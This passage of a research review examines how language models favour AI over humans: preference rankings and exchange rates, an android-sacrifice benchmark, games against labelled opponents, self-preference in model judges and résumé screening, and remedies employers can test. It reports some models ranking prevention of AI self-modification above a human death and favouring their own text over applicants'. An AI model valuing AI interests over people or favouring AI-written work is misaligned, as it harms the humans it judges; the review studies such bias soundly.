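Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task a model is given changes how it ranks outcomes. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before choosing. The overall order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

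When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none under the other three conditions, which included a news article. A researcher's conclusion about whether the model often puts an AI's interests above a human life would therefore depend on which writing task they used.

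Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates varied by a factor of 2.47 across tasks for the median pair of outcomes. This figure isn't directly comparable with the rates in *Utility Engineering*, because Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by the other's instead of finding quantities with equal utility. Such ratios depend on which outcome has a utility of zero, and they become unstable when the second utility is close to zero. The changes in rank don't have these problems, so they are stronger evidence that the task matters. The experiment can't show whether the task changed the models' preferences or their guesses about what a user would want to read.

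Later work has applied similar methods to newer models, though mostly to compare humans with one another. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* found that Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across race and sex, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed large differences, so GPT-4o's rates are a poor guide to other models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (2026) ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It leaves out refusals, which could make a model that usually declines to choose look as opinionated as one that always answers.

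All these choices are hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start the task they had chosen, such as answering one of two questions. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had more consistent preferences. This supports the general claim that models have stable preferences, but the models didn't have to weigh an AI's interests against a person's.

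### Sacrificing an android for a person

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a more direct choice between artificial and human lives. The prompts, based on the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, cast each model as an android. In the simplest dilemma, the model could sacrifice another android to save a person. Every model did so in at least 94% of 118 trials, and GPT-4o did so every time.

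GPT-4o's answers could be consistent with its exchange rates, even though those rates place the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some people. The exchange rates compare years of wellbeing for particular individuals, while the answers concern saving an unnamed person's life. A model could place a high value on an AI's wellbeing and still follow a rule that human lives come first.

The results changed when the model had to kill another android to get information that could protect people. Seven of the 12 models refused in most trials. GPT-4.1 mini agreed to kill the android in every trial, GPT-4o in 23%, GPT-4.1 in 5% and GPT-4o mini in none.

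These refusals don't show that the models valued androids above people, because the new dilemma also made the benefit to humans less direct and required the model to shoot someone. A model that refuses to shoot anyone for information would also refuse if the victim were human, so the test needs a matching version with a human victim. Context also affected the choices here, with nine of the 12 models choosing significantly differently when the team replaced a text-only dilemma with a matching scene from the game, including images and dialogue.

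### Playing against humans and AI

Economic games can show how a model's behaviour changes when only the description of the other players changes. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the other players guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If they all work this out, the best guess falls to about 22, and repeating this reasoning eventually leads to zero.

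Each model played against "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you" 50 times each, for a total of 4,200 trials across all models. The opponents existed only in the prompt. Twenty-one of the models guessed significantly lower against AI than against humans, with average guesses of 19.0 against humans, 5.4 against other AI models and 3.7 against models like themselves.

Kim concludes that these 21 models are self-aware and rank themselves as more rational than other AI models, and other AI models as more rational than humans. But the study selected them because they guessed lower against AI than against humans, which explains why all 21 appear to rank AI above humans. The selection also excluded models whose typical guess was higher against models like themselves than against other AI models, which favours the finding that models rank themselves above other AI models.

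Models may also guess differently against humans and AI because it is good strategy. In experiments, people most often guess between about 22 and 33. If the average is 30, the best guess is 20, which was the models' median guess against humans. Guessing zero against people would usually lose, so the higher guess isn't a mistake that works against them.

The phrase "like you" gives the model another reason to guess lower. If every player gives the same answer, only zero equals two thirds of the average. A model can reach that answer without treating itself as more rational than other AI models.

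The game therefore measures how a model expects others to reason, much as the bets on advisers measured who it expected to be right. It doesn't show whom the model would rather benefit. In a *dictator game*, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. Changing the recipient's label from "human" to "AI" would test generosity without the model having to predict what the recipient will do.

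## Putting the measurements into one framework

Studies of how language models treat AI and humans report choice shares, trust ratings, bets, salary estimates and columns in a payoff table. To compare their results, a reader needs five facts about each one: what the model can favour, which cue reveals it, how the model answers, the reference point, and the size and direction of the effect.

### Describing a result with five entries

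A figure can mislead when one of these facts is missing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés by real job seekers and had models write a new summary for each. The paper reports self-preference of 67% to 82% when models compared their own summaries with the human ones. These figures are the share of comparisons that the model's own summary won minus the share it lost, so 82% means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

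Studies that use ratings need a reference point too. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models score one another's answers to 596 prompts, and three trained people also scored every answer. A model counts as biased if it scores its own answers higher than other answers that people rated equally good.

As before, positive effects lean toward AI or toward the judge's own model.

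| Study | What the model can favour | Cue | Answer | Reference point | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurito and colleagues | AI-style text | Style | Choice | Human judges | +53 points (GPT-4, products) |
| Żatuchin | Own model's text | Style | Choice | Other models as judges | +1.9 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Own model's text over human text | Style | Choice | Equal quality | +67 to +82 points (wins minus losses) |
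| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Own model's text | Style | Rating | Human ratings | About +0.02 for some judges, where most average scores are 0.90 to 1.0 |
| Haverals and Martin | AI-labelled text | Label | Choice | Same text, labels swapped | −34.3 points |
| *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* | Text labelled as the judge's own | Label | Rating, 1 to 7 | Same item, labelled as another model's | +0.43 |
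| Bo and colleagues, ratings (2024) | Algorithm as adviser | Description | Rating, 1 to 100 | Equal trust | −5 to −31 |
| Bo and colleagues, bets (2024) | Algorithm as adviser | Description and track record | Bet | Known accuracy | About +47 points in correct bets (smaller models) |
| Trabelsi and colleagues | AI as a field | Job title | Salary estimate | Same job, other title | About +10% |
| Wang and colleagues | AI recipients over humans | Description of the other group | Payoff column | Two recipients from one group | +0.2 columns, not significant |

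The entries describe an effect but don't settle whether it is bad. Waters and Honenberger give three reasons to object to a bias: it makes a result less accurate, treats someone unfairly, or breaks a rule that the process should follow. A model that bets on the worse adviser is less accurate. A model that prefers products with AI-written adverts is unfair to sellers who write their own. A model that changes its verdict on a passage just because the author's name changed breaks a rule of fair judging, even if nobody can say which verdict was right.

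### One model for a choice between an AI item and a human one

The *odds* of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about +1, 88% has about +2, and 27% has about −1. Statisticians often add up influences on a choice in log-odds because any total converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%.

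For a judge choosing between an AI item and a human one, the log-odds of choosing the AI item can be written as

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β*Q* + *s* + λ*L* + γ*O* + π*F*.

- *Q* is how much better the AI item is, and β is the judge's sensitivity to quality.
- *s* is the judge's preference for AI style.
- *L* is +1 when the labels are correct, −1 when they are swapped and 0 when there are none, so λ is the effect of the AI label.
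- *O* is 1 when the judge's own model wrote the AI item and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium, here in log-odds.
- *F* is +1 when the AI item comes first and −1 when it comes second, so π is the effect of position.

This equation combines terms from the studies' separate analyses, and no single study uses it. It covers only choices between two items, so it excludes salary estimates and divisions of points.

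A judge can prefer AI style and still penalize the AI label. Suppose a hypothetical judge has *s* = +2, λ = −0.8 and all other terms equal to zero. It picks the AI text 88% of the time without labels, 77% with correct labels and 94% with swapped labels. The judge prefers the AI text in all three conditions, but labeling a text as AI makes the judge less likely to pick it.

The label effect for this judge is 77 − 94 = −17 percentage points. A judge with the same λ but no preference for AI style would choose the AI text 31% of the time with correct labels and 69% with swapped ones, an effect of −38 points. The same label term can therefore produce an effect more than twice as large in percentage points when the judge has no strong style preference.

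The eight models in the health study by Sun and colleagues showed the same combination, as did the 13 models that Haverals and Martin tested on science fiction passages. Together, those 13 models chose GPT-4's version 79% of the time without labels, 46% with correct labels and 85% with swapped labels.

### Which terms each study can estimate

| Study | Estimates | Holds fixed | Mixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
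| Laurito and colleagues | Models' preference for AI text beyond people's | Labels (none) | AI style, own model, and any quality that people miss |
| Żatuchin | Own model | Labels (none) | The style and quality of each generator's text |
| Xu and colleagues | Own text against human text, and against other models' text | Candidate, labels (none) | AI style and own model, when the rival text is human |
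| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Quality, own model, model family | AI authorship (all answers), labels (none) | Own model, and tastes that people don't share |
| Haverals and Martin | Labels | Passages | Penalty for the AI label and bonus for the human one |
| *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, labelled test | Self-label | Style, blind scores | Nothing major |
| Bo and colleagues, bets | Track record, description of the adviser | Layout of the prompt | Trust in algorithms, and deference to the user who built one |

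The equation includes position because a judge's position bias pulls results toward 50% even when the order of the items is balanced. Suppose a judge's preference for AI style is +2.2 in log-odds, which means picking the AI text 90% of the time, and position adds or subtracts 3. The judge then picks the AI text 99% of the time when it comes first and 31% when it comes second. The average is 65%, or log-odds of only +0.6.

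Xu and colleagues tried to remove differences in quality by adding measures of each summary's length, tone and wording to a regression. But these features also help make a text look AI-written. If a model prefers AI summaries because of their tone, controlling for tone removes some of the preference the study was meant to measure. As a second check, 18 people each compared 30 pairs of summaries.

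Their comparisons between models better separate a preference for AI style from a preference for the model's own text. GPT-4o's self-preference was over 80% against human summaries, but it didn't consistently prefer its own summaries to other models', so most of its apparent self-preference is probably a preference for AI text. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own summaries, by 69 points over Llama 3.3 70B's and 28 over GPT-4o's, but this could be because it writes summaries that most judges like.

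The labelled test in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* can't estimate the own-model term, because it used selections matched by the judge's blind scores, which would already include any self-preference. The near-zero effect of true authorship in that test shows that the matching worked. The study's evidence on self-preference comes from its blind test.

### Separating a lean toward algorithms from use of the record

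The bets in Bo and colleagues' study also fit the equation if *Q* is the difference between the advisers' track records and the word "algorithm" is the label. In their regression, the smaller 2024 models' log-odds of betting correctly were −0.78 when the human was better and −0.78 + 2.04 = +1.26 when the algorithm was better.

When the human is better, a wrong bet is a bet on the algorithm, so the log-odds of choosing the algorithm were +0.78 when the human was better and +1.26 when the algorithm was better. The midpoint of the two is the lean toward the algorithm, and half the difference between them is the response to the performance record.

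| 2024 models | Log-odds of choosing the algorithm when it is better | When the human is better | Lean toward the algorithm | Response to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | +1.26 | +0.78 | +1.02 | 0.24 |
| Larger | +3.36 | −0.74 | +1.31 | 2.05 |

On this analysis, the larger models leaned toward algorithms slightly more than the smaller ones, although Bo and colleagues describe them as less biased. The larger models made far fewer wrong bets because they responded much more to the track records. A larger model from 2024 might therefore still favour the algorithm heavily when the records are close or missing, which the experiment didn't test.

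### Converting two results into the same unit

*Cohen's h*, which Haverals and Martin report, is another measure of the gap between two percentages:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

Like log-odds, *h* gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, but much less strongly. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 in log-odds and 0.20 in *h*, while a rise from 89% to 99% is 2.50 and 0.48.

For GPT-4's product descriptions, the gap between models and people in log-odds is

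ln(0.89/0.11) − ln(0.36/0.64) = 2.09 + 0.58 = +2.67.

For the literary passages, the gap between correct and swapped labels is

ln(0.298/0.702) − ln(0.641/0.359) = −0.86 − 0.58 = −1.44.

| Result | Percentages | Points | Log-odds | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 products, models against people | 89% and 36% | +53 | +2.7 | +1.18 |
| Literary passages, correct against swapped labels | 29.8% and 64.1% | −34.3 | −1.4 | −0.70 |

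Since *L* goes from −1 to +1 when the labels change from swapped to correct, λ is half of −1.44, or −0.72. This assumes that correct and swapped labels have equal and opposite effects. If they did, the models would have chosen GPT-4's passages 46.5% of the time without labels. They actually chose them 49.4% of the time, so the assumption is a reasonable approximation.

The two gaps now share a unit, but their average of about +0.6 would not describe any judge, because the product result compares models with people, while the literary result compares models with themselves under different labels. Adding −1.4 to +2.7 also does not show how models would choose between labelled adverts, because neither study measured how labels affect judgments of adverts.

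Log-odds also depend on how consistent the judges are. If two judges have the same taste but one answers more randomly, that judge's choices will be closer to 50% and its log-odds closer to zero. Pooling judges can also hide differences between them. People chose the products with GPT-4's descriptions 36% of the time, which could mean that everyone chose them about a third of the time, or that about a third of people always chose them and the rest never did. The pooled log-odds are the same in both cases.

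### Applying one study's reference point to another

Subtracting one group's result from another's is meaningful when both groups did the same task with the same texts. People and models both judged the literary passages, so human judgments can serve as the reference point there, as they did for adverts in Laurito and colleagues' study.

| Labels | Models choosing GPT-4's passage | People choosing it | Models minus people (points) |
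|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% | −5.9 |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% | −18.0 |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% | +2.6 |

Without labels, the AI–AI bias is −5.9 points, so the preference for AI text seen in product descriptions does not appear here. The evidence for a bias in the opposite direction is weak because the 95% intervals for models (46.5% to 52.3%) and people (52.1% to 58.5%) overlap slightly.

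With correct labels, the models chose the AI passage 18 points less often than people did, and with swapped labels, slightly more often. The models' label effect of −34.3 points is larger than either gap because it compares their choices under correct labels with their own choices under swapped labels. People had a label effect of −13.7 points, so the models' effect was 20.6 points stronger.

The standard of equal quality, under which a fair judge chooses each description half the time, can also apply to the product test. Models then have a bias of 89 − 50 = +39 points toward GPT-4's text, and people have a bias of 36 − 50 = −14 points, which favours the seller's text. On this standard, about a quarter of the 53-point gap comes from people favouring human text.

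### Comparing ratings on different scales

Ratings need to be put on a common scale before they can be compared. Dividing each gap by the length of its scale gives 5% to 31% for the 2024 trust ratings and 7% for the label "your own selection".

This is still a poor comparison, because some judges use more of the scale than others. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they vary, partly corrects for this. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the self-label added 0.57 points to ratings of how well the story ideas depended on one another. The standard deviation of these ratings was about 1.6, so the effect was about 0.36 standard deviations. But if a judge gives almost everything the same score, the standard deviation is tiny, and even a trivial shift will look large.

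Another option is to divide a bonus by the judge's sensitivity to quality, which Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate separately for each judge. In one of their simulations, a judge's score rises by 0.8 for each point of human-rated quality, and the judge adds 0.25 to the scores of its own answers. If people rate its answer and another answer both at 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. For the judge to score them equally, the other answer would need a human rating 0.25/0.8 = 0.31 higher. If the judge had the same bonus but a sensitivity of 0.2, the other answer would need a rating 1.25 higher.

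This approach relies on the human ratings. If a judge rates long answers higher than people do and also tends to write them, its length bias may show up in the regression as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked this by adding length to the regression, and the estimates barely changed. They also found that GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from their own model family. In a study with only one model per company, this could look like a preference only for the judge's own answers.

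*Ordered logistic regression* estimates effects on ratings in log-odds, the same unit used for choices. It treats a rating as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the score is above 3 and whether it is above 4. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used it because their scales had three, five or seven points. In their analysis, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers.

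Turning ratings into choices can change the direction of a result. Claude 3 Sonnet's trust ratings averaged 5.1 points lower for algorithms than for humans across all 27 tasks. But on the six tasks that Bo and colleagues also used for bets, it rated the human higher less than half the time.

### Why the number of models matters

Asking one model the same question a thousand times provides little evidence about other models. A hospital that wants to know whether its own assistant is biased needs many trials on many cases with that assistant. For a claim about language models in general, the number of models tested is usually a better guide to how much evidence there is than the number of trials.

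For the literary test, Haverals and Martin report a label effect with a magnitude of 0.70 (Cohen's *h*) across 3,488 answers, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.78. The 13 models' individual effects varied widely and averaged about 0.73. If each model counts as one observation, the interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.92, more than twice as wide. The effect is still clearly above zero, but its size in a typical model is less certain.

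For small effects, the unit of analysis can change the conclusion. When Żatuchin analysed individual choices, the pooled own-model premium was +0.135 in log-odds, almost four times its standard error. When he compared models instead, the premium was +0.049 and not significant (*p* = 0.27).

Adding models can also take fewer answers than adding trials for a similar gain in the chance of detecting a bias. Żatuchin calculates that a study with five models and 200 trials for each pairing of judge and generator would have a 66% chance of detecting an own-model premium of five points. Raising the trials to 3,000 per pairing would increase this to 85% and require 75,000 answers. Using eight models with 200 trials per pairing would increase it to 86% and require 12,800. The models should come from several companies, since models from the same company may share preferences and don't count as fully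 separate evidence.

### An experiment that estimates all the terms

A researcher could estimate the terms together in one experiment that varies the actual source, the displayed label, whether the judge's own model wrote the text, and the response format. Ten models, two from each of five companies, could write descriptions of 100 products from the same lists of facts. The same ten models would then judge each description against the seller's. With two models per company, the researcher could distinguish a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for text by models from the same company.

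The judges would see each pair in both orders under five label conditions: no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, an AI label on the AI text alone, and a human label on the human text alone. The last two separate the penalty for an AI label from the bonus for a human label. With 10 judges, 10 generators, 100 pairs per generator and 2 orders, each condition requires 20,000 choices, or 200 for each pairing of judge and generator. By Żatuchin's calculation, that would give a 92% chance of detecting a five-point own-model premium.

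The judges would also rate each description separately, under the same single labels and two more, "your own text" and "another language model's text". The ratings would show whether a bias found in choices also appears when the judge sees one text at a time. The "your own text" label would need its own term in the equation, because a judge may respond to it differently from a plain AI label.

People would do the same choice task, with about 200 in each label condition, so one person's taste could change the average by only about half a percentage point, compared with about 17 points in the product test by Laurito and colleagues. As in the literary test, each person should see only one condition. Models can do all the conditions, as long as each prompt starts a new conversation.

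A second group of people would measure quality, for example by using each description to answer factual questions about the product. Their task should not involve choosing the text they like, because if the same preferences served as both the measure of quality and the human reference point, any human preference for AI style would count as quality.

The analysis should include separate style, label, own-model and position terms for each judge, and check whether the terms are additive. They may not be, since correct labels on the science fiction passages lowered the log-odds of choosing GPT-4's version by about 1.5, while swapped labels raised them by only 0.4. Those figures come from fewer than 40 answers per condition. Repeating the experiment with short stories would show whether the same judges prefer AI style in adverts but not in fiction, and whether an AI label reduces preference for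 an advert as much as for a story.

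## Reducing these biases in working systems

An employer who screens applicants with a language model can change how the model judges them without knowing the exact size of each bias. Xu and colleagues measured bias in hiring and the effect of two ways of reducing it.

### How much an AI-written summary helped

Xu and colleagues chose résumés from before language models were in wide use and replaced only the opening summary. Each model wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words based on the rest of the résumé. It was then given its own summary and the applicant's, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the stronger candidate.

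Eight of the nine models usually picked their own summary, by a margin of 26 to 98 points (wins minus losses). With controls for the writing and for how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé, the margin was 67 to 82 points for six of the models, 28 for Mistral 7B, 12 for Llama 3.2 3B and about zero for Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B favoured their own summaries even where human raters preferred the applicant's.

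Many applicants only ask a model to polish what they wrote. When the team tested this kind of editing, GPT-4o's margin after the same controls was about 49 points instead of 82, and DeepSeek-V3's was about 64 instead of 72.

The team estimated the effect on shortlists by running 30 simulated searches in each of 24 occupations. Each search had five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with their own summary and once with the judge's. The judge shortlisted four of the ten entries, so an unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average. The AI-written entries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting and the smallest in fields such as agriculture. If the 60% is a ratio, shortlists with that gap had about 2.5 AI summaries and 1.5 human ones on average. The paper uses the same wording elsewhere for a difference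 in percentage points, which would mean a more lopsided shortlist.

Xu and colleagues describe this as an advantage for applicants who use the same model as the employer. But the simulation included no summaries by other models, so using a different model might have helped applicants as much. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it picked DeepSeek-V3's more often, by 39 points.

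### An instruction and a vote

The team tried two remedies. One was to instruct the judge not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI wrote the résumé. The other was to take a majority vote among the judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little or no self-preference.

| Judge | Margin for its own summaries | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
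| GPT-4o | +82 | +61 | +30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +79 | +30 | +23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +72 | +60 | +29 |

The instruction is very easy to add, but its effect varied widely between judges. The vote reduced bias more, though perhaps because the small models voted almost at random. Neither the source of a summary nor its measured quality explained much of their choices.

Even if the two extra voters chose at random, they would cut GPT-4o's margin from 82 points to 41. Half the time they would agree with each other and decide the result, and the other half their votes would cancel out and the main judge would decide. Two related models that agreed with each other more often than that would cut the margin further. But random votes also reduce accuracy. If the main judge alone picks the better candidate 90% of the time, the three-way vote would do so only 70% of the time (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%). The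 study didn't measure accuracy after either remedy, so the smaller margins don't show that the judges became better at screening.

### Matching the remedy to the bias

Other remedies target different biases, and each has its own cost.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove author labels | Attribution bias | Preferences based on the text | None |
| Judge with and without labels | Attribution bias, by exposing it | Preferences based on the text | One more verdict per case |
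| Show both orders | Position bias | Preferences based on text or labels | One more verdict per case |
| Rewrite items into one style | Preference for AI style, some self-preference | Shared opinions, attribution bias | One rewrite per item |
| Use several model families | Preference for one's own model or family | Preferences that all the models share | One verdict per added judge |
| Check against people or facts | Any bias the standard doesn't share | Bias in the standard | Staff time |

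The hiring test had no labels, so removing them would not have helped. Removing labels can even increase a bias toward AI, as it did with Haverals and Martin's science fiction passages. There, the AI label had been offsetting a preference for the AI text. An employer who needs to know whether applicants used AI can record the answer separately and keep it out of the judge's prompt.

The employer can run a sample of cases with and without labels to see how much the labels matter. Some verdicts change by chance, so the employer should also repeat the unlabelled prompt. The comparison can't show which verdict is right, and having a person review every changed verdict could be expensive if labels matter as much as they did for literary passages.

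### What showing both orders costs

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls to the model. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this method with five judges, counting a pair as a tie if the winner changed with the order. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, agreement with human verdicts rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, agreement fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because a tie is always wrong there.

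Judging each pair of answers in both orders, with a scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. Its verdicts also depended less on order, so ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% with the same method, at about $0.001 per comparison instead of $0.015. But on LLMBar the method lowered Llama 3.3 70B's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning in a single order raised it to 70.5%, so a second order isn't always worth the extra cost.

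If few verdicts reverse when the order of the texts changes, an employer could send those to a recruiter instead of calling them ties. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that changing the order reversed 55.4% of verdicts across four judges, and 78.8% for Gemma 2. Inconsistency alone can't explain Gemma's rate, because if a judge picks its preferred text with probability *p* each time, the two orders disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. A higher rate means the judge is following position, and the employer should probably replace it.

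### Judging one quality at a time

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* tested a remedy that only changes the prompt. The judge compared two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. The idea is that a familiar style has less influence when the judge has to answer a specific question, such as which answer is more accurate.

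Among four judges with a strong bias toward their own text, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. Bias in the other three fell by less than 20% on average. The paper reports that the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers, but the longer replies cost more to generate. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before an overall verdict did not reliably help and sometimes increased the bias slightly.

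All the answers in this test came from AI models, so the test doesn't show whether the method would help human writers. A judge that rates AI prose as clearer, deeper and more logical could favour it on every question.

### Rewriting items into one style

Formatting is the easiest part of style to remove. Soumik showed judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik recommends giving all items the same formatting before judging them.

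In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an attractive or humorous style. They measured self-preference as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gave them. In four examples highlighted in the paper, rewriting cut this gap by 30% to 61%. The gap fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5 7B. Żatuchin summarises the reduction as a third to a half, which is a fair middle estimate but narrower than the range in these examples.

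The effect of rewriting answers before they are judged depends on which model rewrites them. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models judge answers to reading-comprehension questions. When a separate model replaced two words in a judge's wrong answer with synonyms, the judge became less likely to choose that answer over a correct one. But when the judge paraphrased the other answer, so that both were in its own style, it chose its own wrong answer more often. Mahbub and Feng suggest that without a difference in style, the judge picked the answer it agreed with.

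Both studies compared AI answers with one another, so the benefit for human writers is unknown. In hiring, a rewrite could also drop or invent a qualification, and if the job involves writing, it would hide how well the applicant writes. Asking every applicant to fill in the same short factual form would avoid these problems and leave less prose to judge.

### Using judges from several model families

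Awuni and colleagues tested judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families on answers from all four. No judge saw its own output, but each family's answers still got more support from the judge from the same family than from the other three. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7.

A panel with one judge per family gives every AI candidate one related judge. When only one of the two candidates had a related judge, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of the balanced panel.

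As with the own-model premium, anyone checking a panel for this bias should compare how different judges treat the same family's answers. Awuni and colleagues found a bias of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi this way. When they instead compared how one judge treated different families, the bias appeared to be 16.0 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were stronger.

A mixed panel would probably do little for an applicant who writes without AI, because all its judges are language models. If every judge prefers AI text, as all five models in Laurito and colleagues' product test did, the majority will too. If four judges each compare the texts in both orders, each comparison also takes eight calls instead of one.

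### Checking against people and facts

To find a preference that all the models share, an employer needs a standard that doesn't come from a model. Human ratings are one option, but they are expensive. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* reports that it cost $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimates that having three people rate each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Scores from models may be adequate for comparing AI models with one another, but in a comparison of AI text with human text, they could contain the bias the employer is looking for.

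People also disagree about quality. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs. Factual standards are better where they exist. For example, an employer can compare the model's choices with results on a work test. The employer has to test some randomly chosen applicants even if the model rejected them, because otherwise it won't discover good applicants whom the model turned away.

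### When a remedy goes too far

Correcting for an assumed bias can create the opposite bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in both presentation orders only 19.3% of the time, but picked similar answers by other models 42.2% of the time. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* suggests that this is overcorrection, although it didn't test the cause. Penalising Claude's own answers to prevent self-preference would widen this gap.

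Overcorrection is also likely if the original measurement was too high. On reading-comprehension questions, Roytburg and colleagues first measured a self-preference of 30.0 points for Qwen2.5 7B. After they subtracted the model's preference for other models' wrong answers, it fell to −6.5. A developer who subtracted the full 30 points would put the model's own answers at a 36.5-point disadvantage.

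Fixing only one of two opposing biases can have the same effect. The hypothetical judge in the previous section preferred AI style but penalised the AI label. If rewriting removed its style preference but the labels stayed, it would choose the AI text 31% of the time, down from 77%. Removing the labels as well would bring the rate to 50%.

To test a screening system for overcorrection, an employer can count its mistakes in each direction. Suppose there are 200 pairs of applicants, each with one who used AI and one who didn't, and work tests show that the AI user is better in 100 pairs and the non-user in the other 100. These are invented results for three versions of the system.

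| | Correct when the non-user is better | Correct when the AI user is better | Mistakes favouring AI minus mistakes favouring humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 40 − 4 = +36 |
| Two coin-toss voters | 55 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 45 − 27 = +18 |
| Penalty for AI text | 92 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 8 − 30 = −22 |

An employer's choice of method would depend on whether they looked only at the size of the lean or only at accuracy. The coin tosses leave the smallest lean, but they reduce the number of correct choices from 156 to 128. The penalty is the most accurate, with 162 correct choices, but it now puts AI users at a disadvantage.

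A fixed penalty is also unlikely to suit every job. The advantage of AI-written summaries in the hiring simulation varied between occupations, so a penalty set for sales could overcorrect in agriculture. A penalty based on fully AI-written summaries could also be too harsh on applicants who only used AI to polish their own. The employer should test the remedy separately for each type of job, using pairs that weren't used to design it, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.
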